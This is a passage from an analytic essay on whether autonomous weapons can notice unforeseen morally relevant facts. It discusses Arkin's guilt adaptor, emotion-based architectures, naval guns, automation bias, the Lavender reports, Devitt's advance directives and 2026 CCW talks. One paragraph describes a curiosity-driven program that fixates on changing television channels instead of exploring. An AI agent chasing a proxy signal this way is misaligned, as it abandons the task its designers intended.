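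Suppose the robot on the lieutenant's road mistakes the man with the spade for a bomb-layer and shoots him. It records one dead combatant and no civilian harm. The adaptor compares this recorded outcome with the prediction, but both depend on the same mistake, so the robot's guilt value stays at zero.

If the villagers tell the operator the next morning that the man was a farmer, the adaptor can add 0.75 × (1 + 50) = 38.25. A second farmer's death would bring the value to 76.5 and a third to 114.75, which is over the maximum. On the earlier figures, one in ten of the men who look like bombers is a farmer, so the robot would shoot about 30 men before it lost its last weapon, assuming that somebody identified every farmer and the mission lasted that long. Withdrawing the bombs first would make little difference, because the robot could still kill farmers with its chain gun. On a mission of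 high importance, where a was 0.5, the robot would lose its last weapon only after killing four farmers.

The robot never connects digging with irrigation. Until it is disarmed, it is as ready to shoot the next farmer as it was the first. Disarming it prevents that, but also leaves it unable to stop a bomber. The adaptor has reacted to wrongs that people recognised, but has not detected any new relevant fact. The design includes a review after the mission, which might produce new prohibitions for the governor. Arkin and colleagues had not yet built that part when they described the adaptor, and whoever carried out the review would still have to find out about the canal.

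The adaptor also does not respond to harm that the governor predicted correctly. In the scenario with the convoy and the taxi, if the governor predicted that one passenger would die and one did, d − d̂ would be zero and the robot would register no guilt. This is because the design limits guilt to unintended effects, but many soldiers would still feel guilty about the passenger.

Even so, the adaptor has one advantage over a list of prohibitions. Briggs describes the guilt value as an alternative that takes less work than a full diagnosis, because the robot becomes more cautious without having to identify which rule or circumstance caused the fault. It can therefore respond to a mistake whose cause no designer foresaw, as long as somebody notices the harm. Briggs suggests treating the guilt value as a measure of how far the robot should trust its own ethical competence. On that reading, the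 adaptor gives the robot a reason to doubt itself after people have died, but does not identify what it should look for next time.

### Emotions that act before the decision

LIDA, a model of the mind by the computer scientist Stan Franklin and his colleagues at the University of Memphis, gives emotion an earlier role. It follows Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many unconscious processes compete and the winner's information becomes available to all the others. LIDA repeats a short cycle several times a second:

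1. Input from the senses activates items in memory, some of which carry feelings.
2. The system uses these items to build a model of the current situation.
3. Small programs called attention codelets each look for a particular kind of content in the model, and gather what they find into coalitions.
4. The coalitions compete, and the most active one wins.
5. The system broadcasts the winner's content to all its parts, which propose actions, and then selects one.

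Feelings make a coalition more active, so they help determine what LIDA attends to before it decides anything. Wendell Wallach, Franklin and Colin Allen described in 2010 how this could support moral decisions. When LIDA deliberates, one process proposes an action and others may object. If none objects before a timer runs out, the search ends and the action goes ahead.

In the lieutenant's case, suppose that the metal plate and the earth bank beside the channel each start with an activation of 0.5. Fear of bombs adds 0.4 to the plate, which wins by 0.9 to 0.5. If the system had once killed a farmer beside a channel, however, it might have learned a strong aversion that would add 0.5 to the bank. The bank would then win by 1.0 to 0.9, and the system might consider what the channel was for, a question that Arkin's adaptor could not produce. But the example works only because some codelet could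 pick out the channel and earlier experience had attached the right feeling to it. Without that experience, the plate would win.

*Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) proposes that robots should acquire such feelings by growing up among people. It rejects externally imposed rules like Asimov's laws of robotics, which would require a robot to understand every rule, foresee every consequence and perceive every situation accurately. Instead, the robot would start with values that come from its own "physiology", which consists of simulated hormones and variables that it has to keep within bounds. It would then learn right from wrong by dealing with people and watching them deal with each other.

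In their basic scene, a robot watches one person hit another, who cries out in pain. The robot should recognise the harm, work out who caused it, feel something like anger or compassion, and then protest or step in. It represents its emotional state with four numbers, for hope, fear, relief and frustration. It calculates how good or bad the state is with a weighted sum that adds hope and relief and subtracts fear and frustration. A second weighted sum gives its arousal, which can also determine how much attention it pays to whatever caused the emotion.

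For example, suppose the robot expects a blow to land and has a fear of 0.8 and a hope of 0.1. The value of its state is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. If all four weights for arousal are 1, its arousal is 0.9, so it pays close attention. If the blow misses, the fear turns into relief, and the value rises to 0.9 while arousal stays the same. The social emotions work similarly. Shame is the expectation of other people's disapproval, and pride is the expectation of their praise.

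The proposal does not require a complete list of morally relevant facts, because the robot could come to fear anything it had learned to associate with harm. People's reactions could also alert it to facts it does not know. If villagers start screaming when the robot aims at the man with the spade, the robot has probably missed something that matters, even if it cannot tell what. The interpreter might then have time to explain.

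But villagers may scream just as loudly for a bomber as for a farmer. The same problem affects what the robot learns after a killing. It sees a family weeping and has to connect their grief with something in the scene, which contained darkness, a road, a spade, a metal plate and a channel. The weeping doesn't show that the channel is what matters. Because families weep for both farmers and bombers, the robot might learn that killing people causes grief, which is true and worth knowing, but not whom it may lawfully shoot. It would need somebody to tell it which deaths were mistakes, and enough examples to work out what those deaths had in common.

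### Fear and anger in soldiers

Emotions also lead people to kill when they should not. In arguing that robots might behave better than people, Arkin cites a 2006 survey by a US Army mental health advisory team of more than 1,300 soldiers and over 400 Marines in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 percent of each group agreed that they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as those with low levels to report mistreating noncombatants.

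The survey relied on what people were willing to admit, so the true figures may be higher. It also does not show that anger caused the mistreatment, because heavy fighting might make soldiers both angrier and more violent. Still, the finding fits de Sousa's account well. A soldier who sees every villager as an insurgent has stopped looking for the facts that distinguish one villager from another. His anger has restricted what he considers, as emotions are supposed to do, but it has excluded the facts that mattered most.

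Lin, in *Robots in War*, considers it an advantage of robots that adrenaline and stress would not affect them. Damasio's patient is a small example. The day before he failed to choose a date, he had driven to the clinic over icy roads. He told Damasio that he had calmly watched a driver ahead of him brake in panic and skid off the road, and had then driven safely across the same ice. His injury seems to have helped him then, because he knew what to do and fear could only have interfered.

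Other emotions make people hold fire. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers who had recently lost friends to mines and booby traps killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of people hiding from them, and arranged to fly the group out. It is hard to explain his actions or the soldiers' without mentioning emotion. A designer might hope to copy Thompson's compassion and leave out the soldiers' rage. Arkin and colleagues found no model of compassion good enough to include directly, but they argue that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war already shows compassion in its conduct. That is plausible for wounded soldiers, whom the law mentions, but less so for the insurgent commander burying his son, whom the law allows the lieutenant to attack.

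Fear is a particular problem for Balkenius and colleagues, who want a robot's morality to start from what is good or bad for the robot itself. A robot can hold fire because it has no life to lose, but one that feared damage would have a motive to shoot first. Designers could weaken the fear, but they would then rely less on the robot's own values and more on a limit imposed from outside.

### Signals without feelings

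In *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, Gomila and Amengual (2012) distinguish between keeping a robot's behaviour within permissible limits and equipping it to take part in moral life. They use Arkin's architecture as an example of the first. For the second, they argue that a robot would need motivations of its own, so that it could appraise events by how they affected what it cared about. They also observe that robots that rely on moral rules and formal inference face the frame problem.

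If they are right, a robot with no concerns could not really feel guilt. It might still detect relevant facts, because the benefits that de Sousa and Evans attribute to emotion come from its effects on attention and search. A chess program that abandons a bad line of play when a score falls saves as much time as it would if it dreaded losing. The arousal value that Balkenius and colleagues propose is just a weighted sum, so it would direct a camera equally well in a robot that felt nothing.

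Engineers have built one such signal, a simple counterpart of curiosity. The program predicts what it will observe next and seeks out places where its predictions fail. This is attractive for an isotropic problem because nobody has to list what might be surprising. Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) found that programs with no other goal could make good progress in many video games. But when the researchers put a television in a simulated maze and let the program change the channel, it tended to stay at the television and keep changing channels, because it could never predict the next picture.

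On a roadside, such a program could spend all night watching leaves move in the wind. If it had watched the valley for long enough, it might be able to predict that a man would open an irrigation channel on the night his field was due for water. It would then have learned the pattern the lieutenant needed, but its curiosity would give it no reason to report something it could already predict.

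## Restricting the setting or keeping a human decision

An army that cannot build a robot able to notice every fact that might matter can send its robots only to places where unforeseen facts are unlikely to change the decision, or it can leave the decision to a person. Navies have relied on restricted settings for decades.

### Missiles at sea, people in a town

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming objects without human approval. Radar can first detect a missile flying just above the waves at a distance of roughly 30 kilometres, when it comes over the horizon. At 300 metres a second, the missile reaches the ship in 100 seconds, and the gun can hit it only in about the last five seconds.

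Reasoning about whether a warship's anti-missile gun should fire is still isotropic, but very few facts ever change the answer. Hardly anything else flies towards a warship as low and fast as a missile, missiles carry no people, and a wasted burst usually falls into the sea. A fact the designers left out is therefore unlikely to affect whether the gun should fire, and if it does, the resulting mistake is unlikely to kill anyone.

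Mistakes still happen. In February 1991, an Iraqi missile approached the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby escort, the USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri. The decisive fact in judging whether to fire was that a friendly ship had just released the chaff.

A patrol in a town has none of the gun's advantages. Its possible targets are people, who look much like everyone else in the street, and a wrong shot kills one of them. Limits on time help much less there too. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance that at least one arrives during a mission of t hours is

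1 − e^(−λt).

On a desert track where somebody passes once every ten hours, the chance that anyone passes during a mission is under 2 percent for a ten-minute mission, about 10 percent for an hour and 91 percent for a day. An army could therefore make the track fairly safe by keeping missions short. In a street that 100 people enter every hour, the chance is 81 percent after one minute. The formula assumes that people arrive independently of the fighting, but civilians may flee the fighting into the area, and an enemy may drive them there.

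### When civilians enter the area

Civilians can enter an area after a commander has declared it empty, so somebody or something has to detect them. This can be fairly easy for a weapon that targets tanks, because it can call off an attack whenever it detects a person nearby, without working out who the person is. This is a form of refusal by default, and it lets the enemy protect a tank by parking it beside a school. A weapon that targets people cannot use the same test, because a civilian who walks in looks like a target.

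Restricting where a robot operates can establish who is likely to be there, but not why a particular person has come. The strip between North and South Korea is about as restricted as a setting on land can be. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier, Oh Chong-song, drove up to the border at Panmunjom and ran across while his comrades shot at him. South Korean soldiers dragged him to safety. A sentry robot programmed to treat anyone crossing from the north as an attacker would have shot at him too.

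Civilians can be present at sea too. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had checked a timetable of civilian flights but missed this one, apparently because they confused the time zones. Restricting a gun to use at sea would not have protected the passengers, but restricting its targets to objects just above the waves would have, because the airliner was thousands of metres up.

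Some objects are lawful targets only because of how people are using them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike, looking the same throughout. The ICRC therefore wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are much less likely to become civilian between launch and strike.

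This would remove a large class of unforeseen facts, but some would remain. For example, villagers might be stripping an abandoned tank for copper. The target is still a tank, but whether attacking it is proportionate depends on who the villagers are and how many there are. If the weapon can at least detect people, the tank is a far easier case than the bus.

### What reaches the operator

A person who approves every attack could recognize when an unanticipated fact is morally relevant, which the weapon cannot do, but the weapon would then no longer count as autonomous. She can also use only the facts that reach her, and she needs enough time to think about them.

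An operator a thousand miles away might be watching the lieutenant's road through eight drones. She cannot follow eight video feeds at once, so software scans them and alerts her when it classifies someone as probably laying a bomb. Her screen shows a twelve-second infrared clip of the man with the metal plate, a box around him, the figure "90 percent" and two buttons. The software has discarded the previous hour of video, which showed him walking along the canal and checking the banks. Even if she grew up on a farm and knows about irrigation, nothing on the screen would make her think of it.

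The selection is also biased against the man. The software picked those twelve seconds because they resemble bomb-laying, so the operator sees the evidence for firing and little of the evidence against it. She can connect any two facts she has, as isotropic reasoning requires, but the software has already used a closed list of features to select those facts.

Time may be just as short. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in *+972 Magazine*, quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using a system that identifies militants and described Lavender as a database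 for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each target but considered hardly any facts.

Operators also tend to trust the machine. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing its crew of two. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also criticised the criteria for recognising such missiles, which covered many types from around the world instead of the few Iraq might have had. It thought the Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

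Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97 percent. When the aid recommended something that the gauges clearly contradicted, students followed it about two times in three. The students were not professional pilots and the task was not combat, but they could check the aid against gauges that were always accurate, which an operator watching a distant road cannot do.

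Experience with AI seems to reduce over-reliance on it, though not steadily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and those who knew more were less inclined to. Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer such errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy.

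Trusting a machine too little can also be deadly. The Vincennes's computers recorded that Flight 655 was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain might have decided differently if they had read the numbers correctly. Adding a person therefore does not always improve on the machine, and the benefit depends on whether that person can recognise when the machine is wrong.

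The invented figures for the roadside show how small the benefit can be. Of 1,000 men who looked like bombers, 100 were farmers. If the operator accepts four in five alerts without checking, and recognises half of the farmers when she does check, she saves ten of them. She would save more if each alert came with the previous hour of video, the phone number of somebody in the village, and ten minutes to call. But armies want automation largely because it is fast and needs few people, and giving operators the time and information to notice unexpected facts would remove much of that advantage.

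### Deciding beforehand

If an attack leaves a person too little time to decide, they could decide beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which a commander signs before an autonomous system goes out of contact. She models them on the medical documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

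The commander would first rehearse missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow the simulation down for systems that act faster than people can follow, and speed it up for those that do little for weeks, such as a submarine drone crossing an ocean. The directive would then describe the system, the terrain, weather and missions it could handle, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who was responsible for what. During the mission, the system would compare what it sensed with the scenarios in the directive and take the prescribed actions. Devitt claims that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have such a directive, so that there is a record of who authorised what and why, but she does not argue that armies should use these weapons.

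A month of preparation has an advantage over a decision made in 20 seconds. Somebody from the valley might mention irrigation, and the team could then forbid attacks on anyone digging near the canal. The team could also ask what a stranger would get wrong about the place, which no operator would have time to do during an alert.

But isotropy applies to decisions made in advance at least as much as to decisions made on the spot, because the decider has to judge what is relevant before all the facts exist. Suppose a commander signs a directive at nine in the morning for a drone that will be out of contact until three, and at noon both sides agree to a ceasefire. A prudent commander would anticipate this and program the drone to stop unless it receives a renewed authorisation every half hour, although the enemy could then disable it by jamming the signal. The commander is less likely to anticipate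 that one side will send its negotiators in a captured army truck because their car has broken down.

Soldiers also receive orders in advance, but they can depart from them. Devitt recounts that at Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. The autonomous system she describes could not revise its directive or act outside it. This makes the system easier to control, but it also means the system will carry out a plan even when the reasons for it no longer hold.

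Devitt reports a wealth of evidence that medical directives fail to produce the outcomes that matter to patients, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what later happens. A patient who refused a ventilator with terminal cancer in mind may arrive at the hospital with a severe allergic reaction that would pass within a day. A doctor can see that the case is different and ask the family, but a weapon under a directive would need to detect the difference by itself.

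By analogy with informed consent, Devitt holds that a directive is valid only if commanders decide autonomously, and that they do so only if they have "the full set of relevant facts" about the future deployment. If any fact may turn out to be relevant, nobody can give them that set, so no directive would be valid. A weaker condition, that commanders have made every reasonable effort to learn the relevant facts, seems closer to what the law expects of them and to what Devitt needs.

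The system could stop or ask for help whenever a situation differed from the one described in its directive, but every situation differs in some way, so the system would still have to tell which differences mattered. Devitt acknowledges a similar difficulty. A sensor may identify cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence, and she notes that others have likened recognising such failures to the frame problem.

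Directives therefore suit missions in which little can change between the signing and the attack. One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship. A directive for a week among the villagers would be less suitable, because much more could change in that time.

### Whose standard?

How much the remaining errors matter depends on the standard an acceptable weapon has to meet. Arkin thinks using robots could be justified if they wrongfully killed fewer people than soldiers do. On this view, a robot's failure to notice a funeral counts against it only insofar as it adds to wrongful deaths.

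Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), also defend some autonomous weapons, but they ask whether a weapon distributes risk fairly and reject simply adding up deaths. Engineers do not design a bridge to survive every possible flood, and people who cross it accept a small risk in return for its benefits. Weapons, too, could have a tolerable level of failure, which governments should regulate, provided armies do not make their own soldiers safer by increasing the danger to civilians.

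The two standards can conflict over the kind of mistake that isotropy produces. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten of a valley's 1,000 villagers in a year, more or less at random, so each villager runs a risk of 1 percent. Robots would wrongly kill only eight, but because they have no predicate for water, all eight would be among the 50 people who irrigate fields at night. The robots would pass a simple comparison of deaths, but each of the 50 would run a risk of 16 percent, which would be hard to defend as fair. The risk is concentrated because a robot without that predicate makes the same mistake every time, as does every copy of it, while soldiers' oversights vary with their mood and experience.

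Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argue that good results would not be enough. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, they first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, much as Dancy does. They then object that even a machine that made the right decisions would not be acting for moral reasons. They compare such a machine to a racist who joins the army to kill people he hates but obeys the laws of war. Most of us would be uncomfortable sending him, even if he did exactly what a decent soldier would have done.

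A defender of robots can reply that the racist acts for a bad reason, while the robot, like a bullet, acts for no reason. The commander who sends it has reasons, which may be good. This reply works well when the commander has chosen the target, as with a missile aimed at a particular tank. It is less convincing when she has ordered a robot to attack any bomb-layer it finds during the night, because she has not considered the man it finds. But a general who orders an artillery barrage on a trench has not considered each man in it either, and few people think that this alone makes the barrage wrong. Purves and his colleagues accept that much better results could outweigh their objection and justify some use of robots.

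Sparrow's objection concerns the people under attack. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even enemies at war owe each other a basic respect, which requires the attacker to relate to the target as a person, and that a robot cannot do this. He recognises that long-range weapons already strain this relationship and that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as with the treatment of the dead. His argument is hard to assess because conventions may change as people get used to autonomous weapons. The farmer would probably rather face a disrespectful robot than a respectful soldier who posed a greater risk to him. Who does the killing could matter more to the insurgent commander at his son's grave, whom either the robot or the soldier may lawfully kill.

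If Purves and his colleagues or Sparrow are right, a robot that noticed every relevant fact would still be objectionable. On Arkin's view, or Simpson and Müller's, a robot could be acceptable even if it missed some of those facts. The isotropy problem matters most on these two views, because it affects whether the weapon meets the standard. The dispute mostly does not apply to weapons that only shoot at missiles, because they are not meant to kill anyone.

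### The rules in December 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly.

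A group of government experts drafted possible rules for the CCW. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". People would achieve this by assessing the legal obligations and by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The draft therefore treated limits on the setting as a form of human control. This makes sense, because whoever sets the limits decides in advance which facts the weapon can safely ignore.

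The Red Cross would restrict settings further. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, area, duration, situation and scale, which it argues would keep human judgement in charge. The ban would rule out most cases like the farmer's, since no autonomous weapon could be used to attack a man with a spade, however it classified his actions.

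American policy relies more on judgement. The governing document has been the January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which Devitt quotes, includes systems that operators supervise and can override. A weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but the exemptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The directive does not prohibit targeting people.

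| | Limits on setting | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | Target types, area, duration and number of attacks | Required, partly through those limits |
| Red Cross proposals, 2026 | No attacks on people; only objects military by nature; limits on area, duration and scale | Required, partly through those limits |
| US directive, 2023 | Time and area that the commander intended | "Appropriate levels"; no approval of each attack |

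The experts agreed on a final text on the night of 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened it, and it lost its references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Requiring predictability would have given states a reason to ask how a weapon behaves in circumstances its designers did not expect.

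States also disagree about what human control means. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the September session, Turkey says the text should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. In another transcript, from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose its form. Either a signature before the mission or a person's approval of each shot could then count as control.

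The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the CCW works by consensus. The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.
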